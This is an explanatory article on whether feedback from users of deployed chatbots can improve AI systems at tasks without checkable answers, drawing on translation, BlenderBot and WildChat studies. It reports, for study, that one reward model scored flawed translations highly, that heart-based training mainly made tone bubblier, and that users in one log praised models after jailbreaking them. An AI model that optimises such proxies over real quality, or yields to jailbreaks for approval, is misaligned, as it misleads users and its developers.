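# Whether user feedback from deployed AI systems can improve them at tasks without checkable answers

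## What is usage feedback, and what would count as a capability gain?

Usage feedback is information about the quality of an AI system's answers that comes from people using the system after its release. Some researchers propose training models on it, especially for requests whose answers can't be checked automatically. Suppose a woman types into a chatbot: "My brother wants to borrow money again. Help me write a text that says no without starting a fight." The chatbot writes a draft. She might click the thumbs-up button. She might close the window, which could mean she had what she needed or gave up. She might copy the draft into her messaging app, perhaps after cutting a line about her own bills. Or she might type back: "Too cold. He'll think I'm still angry about last time."

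No program can mark that draft right or wrong. A program could check that it has fewer than fifty words, but that is not what she asked for. A task is verifiable if a program can mark the answer right or wrong, as with a sum or a piece of code that comes with tests. Advice, conversation and essays are mostly non-verifiable. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, give the extreme case of a system that turns a question into a database query, where possibly only one query returns the correct answer. A reply in a conversation has many acceptable versions, and people differ over which is best.

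### Training with a reward

The distinction matters because of how reinforcement learning works. The model in training, called the policy, assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x. The policy produces some answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and an update makes the high-reward answers more likely. Engineers often subtract the average reward first, so that the update also makes below-average answers less likely. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word-pieces, there are 30,000^100 possible texts that are 100 words or word-pieces long, so the method depends on a source of reward that can score any answer the policy produces.

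A program can grade answers to a verifiable task at almost no cost. For other tasks, the usual substitute is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on paid annotators. In a common version, an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, with σ(r(A) − r(B)) as the predicted probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a probability, so equal scores give 50% and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Finally, they train the original model, called the policy, to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point.

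Annotators' preferences are not usage feedback, because annotators judge answers to other people's questions, whereas the woman with the brother has to send the text and live with the result. But her reactions can be used in training in the same ways. Engineers can use them directly as rewards or train a reward model to predict them. If she has written down what was wrong, a model can use her comments to write a better draft and then be trained on it.

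### Three kinds of usage feedback

Older work sorts feedback by whether users are aware of giving it. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) defines explicit feedback as a judgment that people give through an interface, knowing its purpose, and implicit feedback as an inference from what they do for their own ends. More recent papers use "implicit" more loosely. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a heart emoji on a chatbot's message, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) applies it to typed complaints. Sorting feedback by what the user does is less confusing.

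A quick rating is a one-click judgment, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a heart. It takes a second or two, but users get nothing in return and most don't bother. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) reports that users of one commercial search engine clicked its feedback links on fewer than one in 100,000 of the answers it displayed. A company can ask more insistently, but that annoys people.

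A behavioural signal is something the user does that hints at quality without being meant as a rating. Copying a text unchanged counts in its favour, and correcting it counts against it. Han and colleagues also list continuing the conversation and coming back the next day. These signals take no extra effort from the user, but someone has to interpret them, for example by deciding what it meant when the user closed the window. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020), on large conversational assistants, gives the lack of extra effort and scale as the main attractions and noise as the main drawback.

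The written follow-up, the user's next message, costs the most effort. She has to read the answer closely enough to see what is wrong and then put it into words. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, studied WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and found that renewed attempts carrying some feedback averaged 272 characters. In return, though, the user may get a better answer, which no click on a thumb will bring her. Liu and colleagues adopt an earlier scheme with five types, and the loan request can illustrate all of them:

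- rephrasing the request ("Write a short, friendly refusal to my brother");
- pointing out a fault without correcting it ("That's not what I meant");
- pointing out a fault and correcting it ("He's family, so drop the 'kind regards'");
- asking for something that was missing ("And what do I say if he rings me?");
- praise ("Perfect, thanks").

*RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, a 2022 post in the Interconnects newsletter, offered the rule of thumb that more plentiful kinds of feedback are lower in quality, with paid judgments ranked above feedback from ordinary use. Written follow-ups fit that ranking badly because they come from ordinary use, yet a specific complaint can hold more information than an annotator's choice between two answers.

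### Four tests for a capability gain

Training on a signal tends to raise that signal, so a chatbot trained on thumbs-up clicks will probably collect more of them. A capability gain is a stronger claim because it means better performance on tasks outside the training data, as judged by something other than the training signal. A result must pass four tests to support that claim.

1. The improvement appears on tasks outside the training data.
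2. Someone other than the user who gave the feedback confirms it.
3. Tone or length does not explain it.
4. It exceeds what the same effort would achieve if spent on other training.

Predicted user ratings can rise without the output getting better, as an experiment at the online marketplace eBay showed. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used logs in which shoppers gave one to five stars to machine translations of product titles from English into Spanish. A reward model trained on the stars was used to help train a translation model. The predicted user rating rose by 1.49 points, from 53.93, but BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, stayed at 28.4, and the translations needed more editing to match the reference. The reward model had scored seriously flawed translations too highly.

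Another method, training only on titles with five stars, did much better, raising BLEU from 28.4 to 34.4. But training on a random sample of logged translations of the same size, chosen regardless of stars, gave 34.2, which was not significantly different, and training on all the logs gave 34.5. The gain came from exposure to product titles, which the original model had never seen, and the shoppers' ratings added nothing measurable. Without the random sample as a control, the gain would have looked like an effect of user feedback.

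A behavioural signal did better. When a shopper typed a Spanish search query and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the words in the title that matched the query. The rate of such matches on new queries reached 68.1%, against 63.2% for a model trained on the same logs without this reward. BLEU scores were nearly the same (34.5 against 34.4). So the clicks helped beyond exposure to the logs, but mostly with matching queries, which the reward measured directly.

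Language-model experiments have a similar control. Both Jin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues compare answers that a model rewrites after seeing a user's complaint with answers that it writes afresh without seeing it. If the fresh answers work just as well for training, the complaint was not needed. "The same effort" is a loose phrase, because usage feedback is nearly free and paid labels are not. The comparison may come out differently depending on whether one holds constant the number of examples, the computing time or the money spent.

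Independent confirmation requires a reliable judge, which can be hard to find. At eBay, three bilingual annotators re-rated 1,000 of the titles, and their average scores showed no correlation with the shoppers' stars. But the annotators also barely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Disagreement between users and experts therefore doesn't by itself show that the users were wrong.

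Tone also needs care, because getting the tone right is most of the task in the text to the brother. The test is meant to catch gains that disappear when style is set aside. Such gains are a real possibility, since Han and colleagues report that the most visible effect of training on heart reactions at Meta was a bubblier tone. Length is easier to handle. The benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, has a version of its score that corrects for length.

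Tasks can be outside the training data to different degrees. A model that trains on feedback about personal messages and then writes better ones for new users has made a useful improvement at that task. To call it more capable in general, we would want to see it improve at a different task, such as planning a household budget.

### Early systems, 2018 to 2023

The eBay work and the systems below predate today's assistants. The eBay team trained translation models on this kind of feedback from real users, whereas earlier attempts had used simulated users. The 2020 overview by Kreutzer and colleagues describes the resulting method. A deployed system shows each user one answer and stores the prompt, the answer and the reaction, and engineers update the model later from the log. They avoid live updates because some feedback is malicious or misleading. The standard example is Tay, a Microsoft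 chatbot that users corrupted in 2016. Training from logs has statistical limits, including that the log comes from an older version of the model. On-policy data, which comes from the version being trained, avoids that mismatch.

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) added the idea of asking users for corrections. They trained a small "self-feeding" chatbot to estimate from its partner's replies whether the partner was satisfied. When estimated satisfaction was high, the chatbot learned to imitate the partner's reply. When it was low, the chatbot apologised, asked "What should I have said instead?", and learned to predict the answer. The partner's reaction was a far better guide to mistakes than the chatbot's own uncertainty.

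The chatbot was scored on how often it picked the right reply out of 20 candidates. When it was trained on 20,000 examples of conversation between people, adding 120,000 examples from deployment raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. When it was trained on the full 131,000 human examples, adding the deployment examples raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Training on 60,000 human examples and no deployment data gave 39.1%, so the 120,000 deployment examples helped roughly as much as 40,000 more human examples. That makes them a poor substitute unless they are much cheaper to collect. The deployment examples also came from paid crowdworkers who had been told to chat, so the experiment is weak evidence about what real users would volunteer.

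The shift to real users came with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that paid conversations would never reach sufficient scale and might not reflect what people want to talk about. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) described its successor, BlenderBot 3x. They trained a reward model to sort the chatbot's messages into good and bad, then trained the chatbot to produce more of the good and fewer of the bad, over three rounds. On a sample of conversations kept out of the reward model's training, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new model's replies good, against 85.3% for the old one. Nonsensical replies and replies that ignored the user's last message became rarer, so the improvement was probably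 not just in tone.

How much the users' ratings contributed to this is a separate question. A reward model trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users matched the unanimous verdict of three crowdworkers 80.7% of the time. The figure was 88.8% for a model trained on 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers, and 89.2% for one trained on both sources after unreliable users were removed. The comparison somewhat favours the paid labels, since crowdworkers also supplied the test verdicts. The final chatbot relied on a reward model that used both sources. In trials on a smaller version, training directly on the users' clicks brought no significant gain, but using a reward model trained only on those clicks raised the share of replies that the combined reward model scored as good from 83.3% to 89.5%. Training with the combined model gave 90.4%, though the same model was then used for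 both training and scoring. The public conversations were also useful because they gave the crowdworkers realistic material to label.

The test prompts for BlenderBot 3x came from the same website as its training data, so its main result provides no evidence about other tasks. Xu and colleagues provide that evidence in a side experiment, where they retrained the filter that catches unsafe messages, adding labelled messages from the deployment. The filter's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 51.4 to 98.4 on deployment messages. It changed by less than half a point on three public safety datasets and fell from 86.2 to 78.7 on a fourth.

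## Why might deployment supply a training signal that laboratories lack?

Meta and eBay turned to users partly because human data is expensive to collect. A more ambitious argument is that, for most tasks, a laboratory could not get the right data however much it spent.

1. A model gets good at the tasks that it can practise.
2. For most tasks, there is no record of people doing them from which a model could learn.
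3. A simulation can't fill the gap, because it would have to contain preferences that nobody has yet expressed.
4. So the signal has to come from using the model in the world.

### Reed's argument

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes this argument at length. Tom Reed, who used to work at the AI policy institute GovAI, was responding to the forecast that once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, they will soon become superhuman at everything else without leaving the data centre. He expects an isolated system to get better mainly at its own tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

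Reed infers that models need practice from how uneven their abilities are. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise law. He also points to Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. An engineer there spends about a week on an environment that fixes one observed failure in a leading model. If skills transferred easily between tasks, AI companies would have little reason to buy them one at a time. This evidence is indirect, since a company might pay for a quick fix even if the skill would eventually have come from elsewhere. Reed admits that he may be underrating how well such training generalises.

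To show how much data is missing, Reed asks how good AI would be at coding if the Internet had never existed. He guesses that making it good would take tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other tasks lack such data today. Code is unusual because the text online is the work itself. For most jobs, the text online describes the work, comments on it or gives advice, but doesn't record the steps. Reed's example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of published strategy. A model trained on that material learns to write convincing advice, which is a different skill from winning. He compares this to training the program AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of letting it teach itself by playing. He adds that a model's ability to learn more from each example would not help if there are no examples.

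Dominion supports the claim about missing records but not the claim about simulation, because a computer could play millions of games against itself. Reed has two other arguments against simulation. One is that an AI that can't yet do a task is badly placed to tell whether it is improving. He notes that even in coding, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. For a task such as winning an election, only the voters' judgment counts.

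Reed's other argument, which he calls more speculative, comes from economics. Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge needed to run an economy, because millions of people each hold a little of it and reveal it only as they buy and sell. Reed applies this to training data. Data on what customers will want from a new product does not exist until someone offers the product and people respond, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator would lack the inputs.

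He illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a complicated board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks before each game planning his turns alone with the help of strategy threads. About five minutes after the other players start to move, he can no longer use the plan to predict the game.

Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, provides better evidence than this anecdote. Educating Silicon's blog post *Where is the world rich in feedback?* cites a program that learned by playing against itself and became superhuman at two-player versions of the game. It did poorly in games with several human players, because its style of play didn't fit what human allies expect. Reed would predict this result. But Meta dealt with the problem in a later Diplomacy program, Cicero, by penalising moves that strayed too far from human behaviour. Data on how people had already played was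 enough, and Meta did not need to train the program on live games with the public.

The market argument may not cover much of ordinary chat. For example, people have long turned down requests for money, and plenty of letters, novels and advice columns show which refusals are received well. A model of readers' tastes can draw on all of that. But laboratories don't have the details of a particular case, such as that a woman's brother is still upset about the last time he asked her for money.

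### Tasks that a program can check but not repeat

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, reaches a similar conclusion from how reinforcement learning works. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he asks why AI systems have been slower to learn to operate a computer than to write code, when both are easy to check. For example, an online shopping task can be checked by whether the right item arrived.

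Patel argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it thousands of times in parallel, from the same starting point, in an environment that always responds the same way. A thousand agents can practise coding on identical copies of a project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising its checkout. AI companies get round this by building imitation websites, which takes a lot of labour, though Patel expects AI to build them soon. He sees no such remedy for starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result may take months, and nobody can rerun a campaign with one speech changed to see whether it mattered.

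The message to the brother has no checkable answer, and a model can't practise writing it through mass trial and error. The model can write a thousand drafts in minutes, but the woman will read one or two, and her reaction is feedback only on those.

Patel thinks that AI companies are wasting their best source of experience. He estimates that laboratories use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users, and says that this work currently does almost nothing to improve the model. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work beside someone for a week and then receive a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-up, the developers could use on-policy self-distillation, which trains the model to make the same predictions without the week's history as it makes with it. The developers would use the click only to decide whether to keep the week's lessons, which come from everything that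 happened that week, including the mistakes and the facts about how the organisation works. The proposal therefore relies heavily on deployment, but it gives little support to training on clicks alone.

Learning from deployment is hard because training needs many examples of the same thing. Patel's example of successful learning from live use is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers. It learns only which edits users accept, and it has more than 400 million requests a day to learn from. A human colleague would learn plenty from one person's week at work, but current methods need more than that to train a model.

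In an earlier essay, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel predicted a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which many copies of a model do different jobs and pool what they learn. He also observed that supposedly self-reinforcing advantages, such as user engagement with chatbots, had not given any company a lasting lead. He suggested that this was because staff change employers, rumours spread and rivals reverse-engineer one another's products. The chat data may also never have been worth much. The lack of a lasting lead fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence about whether the data was valuable.

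### Rewards before and after the consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) sort rewards by whether the judge has seen the consequences. They call the usual expert ratings "human prejudgement", as when an expert reads a cake recipe and decides whether it looks good. A grounded reward depends on what happens after the model acts, such as whether someone who bakes the cake finds it tasty, how bad a user's headache is after taking the suggested medicine, or how a student does in an exam. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits a model's performance, because the model can't discover a better strategy if the raters don't recognise it as better.

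By this standard, most quick ratings from real users are prejudgements too. Someone who clicks the thumbs-up under a recipe usually hasn't made it yet. When the user says "Too cold. He'll think I'm still angry", she is predicting how her brother will react. Her prediction is far better informed than an annotator's could be, but the grounded reward would be his reply, which the chatbot doesn't see unless she reports it.

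Silver and Sutton propose that user satisfaction shape the model's behaviour indirectly, through changes to its reward function. Suppose a user asks for help learning Spanish. The reward function, itself a neural network, might select the user's exam results as the signal to maximise. If the user later reports being unhappy with how things are going, the developers use that report to adjust which signals the reward function selects or how it combines them. A small amount of human feedback could then steer a large amount of learning from exam results, heart rates or other signals that suit the user's goal.

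This arrangement needs a measurable outcome behind the user's satisfaction, such as a Spanish exam result, and many conversations don't have one. Silver and Sutton's list of grounded signals is also very broad, and includes likes and profit alongside exam results and health measurements. Likes are real events in the world, but a model can get them without giving good advice.

### How much data would a better learner need?

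Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, accepts that data will slow AI progress and denies that it will slow it for long. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

- **quantity**, or more of what a developer already has, such as extra coding exercises of the same difficulty;
- **quality**, or better demonstrations of the same skills, such as experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems;
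- **coverage**, or skills that are absent from the data, such as the process of building a financial model when the data contains only finished ones.

The missing records Reed describes are a gap in coverage. Forethought agrees that AI companies lack data on how to do most real-world jobs, and that this might significantly delay the automation of AI research itself. It disagrees about what happens afterwards, because it expects automated researchers to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Forethought estimates that today's language models learn from between 100,000 and a million times as much text as a person ever processes, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

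Reed anticipated this reply. He doubts that researchers working only in a data centre could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on. Forethought's answer distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm produced networks that mastered each game. Engineers designed the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, for text, but it also works for images and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, and people now use it for string theory. Developers could therefore design a learning algorithm using mathematics and code, test whether it also works for World of Warcraft or specialised accounting software, and check it on a few real-world tasks.

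The human case is the strongest of these examples. AlphaZero could play as many games of Go as it needed, and Transformers learned about images from very large image collections. Both show that an algorithm can move to a new field where data is plentiful, but Reed and Patel are worried about fields where it is scarce. Forethought itself says it is unclear how much the data efficiency of language-model training has improved, and it puts more hope in models that learn from their context as they work.

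Even an efficient learner would have to find out how particular jobs work, a stage Forethought calls the broad-deployment phase. If 1,000 people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience per occupation. Skills specific to one post would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who holds it. Reed is less hopeful about such schemes. In Transformer's news report on the dispute, *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating the job. He expects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take even longer.

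Forethought is more worried that companies will refuse to share their data, since a model trained on a firm's know-how could help its competitors. A high enough price might persuade them, because the data could be worth more to an AI company than to its owner, but Forethought gives an example in which this fails. Three firms in the sandwich business earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4. The two sellers then share $1, down from $2, so no two firms want to sell on their own. An agreement among all three is also unstable, because at least one of them gets $3 or less and could hope for $4 by holding out.

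Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is. It is more confident in exclusive deals, in which only the firm that supplied the data can use the trained model. Overall, it guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the rapid improvement in the data centre.

Both sides therefore accept that models will need some data from the world, but they disagree about how much and how soon. If Forethought's recordings of people doing their jobs are enough, developers could get real-world data without asking users what they think of an answer, and usage feedback would matter less. But a model that learned as quickly as a person would also learn much more from one typed complaint, which would make usage feedback more valuable than it is now.

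### Is a satisfied user a strong enough signal?

Reed argues only that models need real use, which doesn't establish that users' reactions are a good training signal. The signals he has in mind are votes, customers, profits and prototype drones that crash. Someone who asks a chatbot for a drone design may click the thumbs-up on reading it, weeks before the drone crashes. Shoppers' star ratings at eBay also came from real use, and they brought no measurable benefit.

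The market argument is also hard to apply to clicks. A purchase is informative partly because the buyer gives up money they could have spent on something else, whereas a thumbs-up costs nothing. Renewing a subscription is closer to a purchase, but it is a single decision about months of answers, so it doesn't show which ones were good.

Someone could also reject Reed's argument and still favour training on users' reactions because they are cheaper to collect. Perhaps paid annotators or AI judges could supply the same information, but at a higher price.

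Users' reactions look most promising in chat, because for many requests the user is the best judge available. A woman who asks for help with a message to her brother knows how she normally writes to him and what happened last time, which an annotator doesn't know. She also reacts within seconds, while the draft is still in front of her, so there is little doubt about what she is reacting to. Educating Silicon compares sources of reward by speed and cost, and finds that the richest source involving real people is the record of what they do online, such as engagement, clicks on advertisements and purchases. Companies such as TikTok, Meta and Google have built huge businesses on this data.

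The volume of feedback from deployment also helps. If a chatbot answers 100 million requests a day and users rate one answer in a thousand, it collects 100,000 ratings a day, more than Meta's researchers had in total when they trained a reward model on clicks for BlenderBot 3x. With so many ratings, random mistakes by individual users tend to cancel out, but mistakes that most users share remain. For example, if people generally prefer a confident answer to a properly hedged one, more ratings will only establish that preference more firmly.

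These advantages are weaker when the value of an answer depends on what happens later. A couple who ask whether to fix their mortgage rate for two years or five can judge the same evening whether the answer was clear, polite and addressed their question. But whether it was good advice depends partly on interest rates over the next few years. By then they may have forgotten the conversation, and they have no particular reason to go back and rate it. Even if they did, their rating could reflect luck as well as the quality of the advice, and a developer would need many similar cases to separate the two.

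Users' immediate reactions are therefore better evidence of the outcome in some chat tasks than in others. If someone wants a birthday poem to sound warmer, their reaction to the new version is close to the outcome itself. With medical, legal or financial advice, an immediate reaction mostly reflects how the answer comes across. The message to the brother is in between, since she can judge the tone at once but has to wait for his reply.

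### Permission to train on users' conversations

Developers also need permission to use what they collect. OpenAI improves ChatGPT by further training it on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The company also says that users' data improves its models' general capabilities, which is the claim at issue here. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* says sharing is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and opting out applies only to new conversations.

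Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced training on consumer chats in a policy change that took effect on 8 October 2025, postponed from 28 September (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*). Under its current terms, Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts if the user has allowed it (*Is my data used for model training?*). It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that help enforce its rules.

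Anthropic may be able to train on conversations that users rate, even if those users have opted out of training. According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' policies, Anthropic's January 2026 policy allows this for conversations submitted as explicit feedback. Another outside summary, Plushcap's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, gives a retention period of five years for users who agree to training. In principle, that is long enough to connect advice with what the same user says about the result a year later.

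These arrangements mostly exclude business customers. OpenAI does not train by default on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products. API customers can opt in, for example by giving feedback in the Playground, a testing tool. According to Plushcap, Anthropic's consumer terms also do not cover Claude for Work or the API.

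The difficulty of training on business customers' data seriously limits Reed's and Patel's arguments, because businesses often record how things turned out. A support team can see whether a customer came back with the same complaint, and a sales team knows which pitch won the contract. Consumer chats are easier to train on but rarely contain such results. Forethought notes that companies selling AI to businesses currently win customers by promising never to train on their data. It expects exclusive deals that would get around this objection, but the improvement would stay inside one company's version of the model. Reed suggests that AI companies might instead enter industries one at a time and run the businesses themselves. They would then own the records of what worked, but they would also bear any losses.

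## How much can be learned from what users do and say?

Permission to train on conversations gives a developer many answers, but users react to only some of them, and the share depends heavily on the kind of feedback. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat and found that 27.07% opened a conversation, 40.40% made a new request, 26.51% retried the same request with some feedback, 4.77% repeated it without feedback, and 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83.15% of messages were retries with feedback, so long conversations consist mostly of people trying to get a better answer.

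Quick ratings are far rarer. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, probably in part because users have to press and hold on a message to give one. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues inspected 40 products with AI features and found that eight had no feedback buttons. Others put the buttons in a menu or showed them only when the user hovered over the answer. Nearly all the products with buttons asked for negative feedback, but far fewer asked for positive feedback. Some asked for both on their website but only for complaints on a phone. The balance of thumbs-up to thumbs-down therefore depends partly on the design of the interface.

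### How many answers does a test need?

Rare feedback makes small improvements hard to detect. Suppose a company runs an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a chatbot. It wants to detect a 5% relative change in how often users react, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real change of that size. If p is the usual rate of reactions, each version needs about this many answers:

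n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / (0.05p)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. For hearts, p is 0.1%, and detecting a rise from 0.100% to 0.105% takes about 6.3 million answers per version. For feedback that follows 25% of answers, detecting a rise to 26.25% takes about 19,000 answers per version. In both cases, each version collects roughly five or six thousand reactions, and the precision of the test depends mainly on that number.

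The formula treats every answer as independent, but one person's reactions tend to resemble each other, so real tests need more data. A company with 100 million requests a day can still easily collect 6.3 million answers, but it would struggle to run the same test on a narrow topic such as inheritance law, and a small developer might never manage it.

Unlike hearts, written follow-ups must first be picked out from ordinary messages. If a classifier catches 60% of the complaints and wrongly flags 20% of the other messages, a real change of 1.25 percentage points shows up as only 0.5 points, and the number of answers needed rises from 19,000 to about 132,000. That is still far fewer than hearts require. But more data won't help if the classifier's mistakes differ between the two versions, for example because one asks more questions and users' replies to them look like corrections.

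### Finding feedback in conversations

Early work on today's chatbots showed that written feedback is common but hard to extract. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. After they removed offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained, and 77 of these contained a total of 101 instances of feedback. Users rephrased the request in 37 instances, pointed out a fault in 31 (with or without a correction), asked for something missing in 24, and praised the answer in only 9. In a comparable sample from Hancock and colleagues' 2019 chatbot, earlier annotators had found 11 instances in 100 conversations.

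Don-Yehiya and colleagues then used a language model, Mixtral, to find the feedback automatically. It marked 134 passages, of which 58 matched the human annotation (43% precision, 58% recall). Some of the mismatches were debatable. One user asked a model how it worked, then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral classified this as a request for missing information, while the human annotator treated it as a new question. Running the method on the whole collection produced about 174,000 examples, fewer than half of which would be feedback by the annotator's standard if precision stayed at 43%.

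Liu and colleagues made the test harder by labelling every user message after the first, whereas the earlier annotation had marked only the messages that contained feedback. They labelled 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. More than half of the later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. The human annotators agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback (a kappa of 0.70). GPT-4o-mini did much worse, even with an improved prompt. When it labelled whole conversations, it found 36% of the feedback and was correct about 61% of the messages it flagged.

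Their accuracy figures are only a rough guide, because the detailed results are inconsistent about how common feedback was. The results for separating feedback from no feedback imply that about two thirds of the messages contained feedback, while those for sorting messages into praise, complaint or neither imply about a quarter. In both cases, giving every message the same label would have been more accurate than the classifier (67% against 42%, and 75% against 55%). Doing that would be useless for collecting complaints, but the comparison shows that the classifier made many mistakes.

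The figure of 26.51% for WildChat also comes from an imperfect classifier. The prompt that Jin and colleagues published gives GPT-4o the user's first request and the current message, but not the chatbot's answer. One of their examples of a retry with feedback is a user who asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, and then asks how different social classes there interpret it. The second question could mean that the answer left something out, or the user could just be curious.

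A single message can also contain several kinds of feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) calls the feedback in such logs "implicit, composite, and noisy", and points out that existing collections usually give each turn one label or score. A user who writes "Lovely opening, but you've made me sound broke" praises one line and complains about another. If a developer stores the message as a complaint about the whole draft, training will discourage the opening too.

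### Who reacts, and to what?

Even a perfect classifier would give skewed results, because the users who react are not a random sample. Hearts on Meta AI cluster in recommendations, personal writing and emotional conversations with the chatbot, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

An invented example shows how this can mislead a developer. A chatbot answers 100,000 requests for birthday messages and 100,000 questions about tax, and satisfies 80% of users in each group. Among the satisfied users, 0.5% of those who asked for birthday messages give a heart, but only 0.01% of those who asked about tax do, so the chatbot collects about 408 hearts. An update then raises satisfaction to 85% for birthday messages but lowers it to 60% for tax answers. The chatbot now collects about 431 hearts, a rise of nearly 6%, although average satisfaction has fallen from 80% to 72.5%.

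Quick ratings may also miss serious faults. Frik and colleagues asked 13 eBay users to report imagined problems with an AI feature. Users whose problem was an unhelpful or irrelevant answer readily chose the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but some whose problem was a potentially harmful answer instead looked for a way to report it or contact customer support. Participants also disagreed about whether a thumb rated the specific answer or the whole feature. The sample is tiny and the problems were hypothetical, but this confusion matters for training, which has to attribute each click to a particular answer.

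Complaints may reflect a poor prompt rather than a poor answer. One WildChat user asked for "a 2000 word essay" and then objected, "i said 2000 + word". Liu and colleagues scored prompts on qualities such as being specific and requiring problem-solving. In LMSYS, prompts that led to complaints averaged 0.231, against 0.311 for random prompts. In WildChat there was almost no difference (0.317 against 0.314), so poor prompts explain some complaints but not all. Refusals explain few complaints, because they made up a similar share of answers, always under 3%, whether users praised the answer, complained or did neither.

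Some complaints are reasonable but apply only to one person. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A developer who trained on this carelessly would get a model that gives everyone vegan recipes. They had a language model judge whether each complaint should apply to all users who asked the same question, and it judged that 47.9% should. "Too cold. He'll think I'm still angry about last time" would probably fail this test, since it depends on a family history that other users don't share, but it would still be useful for adapting the chatbot to this woman.

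Praise was the most troubling kind of feedback. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, according to an automatic toxicity score. Liu and colleagues read the conversations and found that people tended to praise a model for answering inappropriate requests that it might have refused. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers came from jailbreaking attempts, in which a user tries to get a model to break its safety rules and encourages it when it does. Prompts that led to praise had the lowest quality scores in LMSYS but the highest in WildChat. Liu and colleagues describe LMSYS users as people testing models and WildChat users as people with everyday tasks, so praise can mean different things in different logs.

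### Learning from another model's answers

Users react only to the answers they see, so the log of a model that nearly always writes formally contains few reactions to other styles. This makes it hard for a developer to predict from the log how well a new, warmer model would do.

Importance weighting is the standard correction. It counts a logged answer more heavily if the new policy would write it more often than the old one did. Kreutzer and colleagues give the formula as a loss to minimise. Turned round into an estimate of the new policy's average reward, it is:

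V(π) ≈ (1/T) × Σ δₜ × π(yₜ | xₜ) / μ(yₜ | xₜ)

Here T is the number of logged answers, δₜ is the reward for answer yₜ to prompt xₜ, π is the new policy, and μ is the old policy that produced the log.

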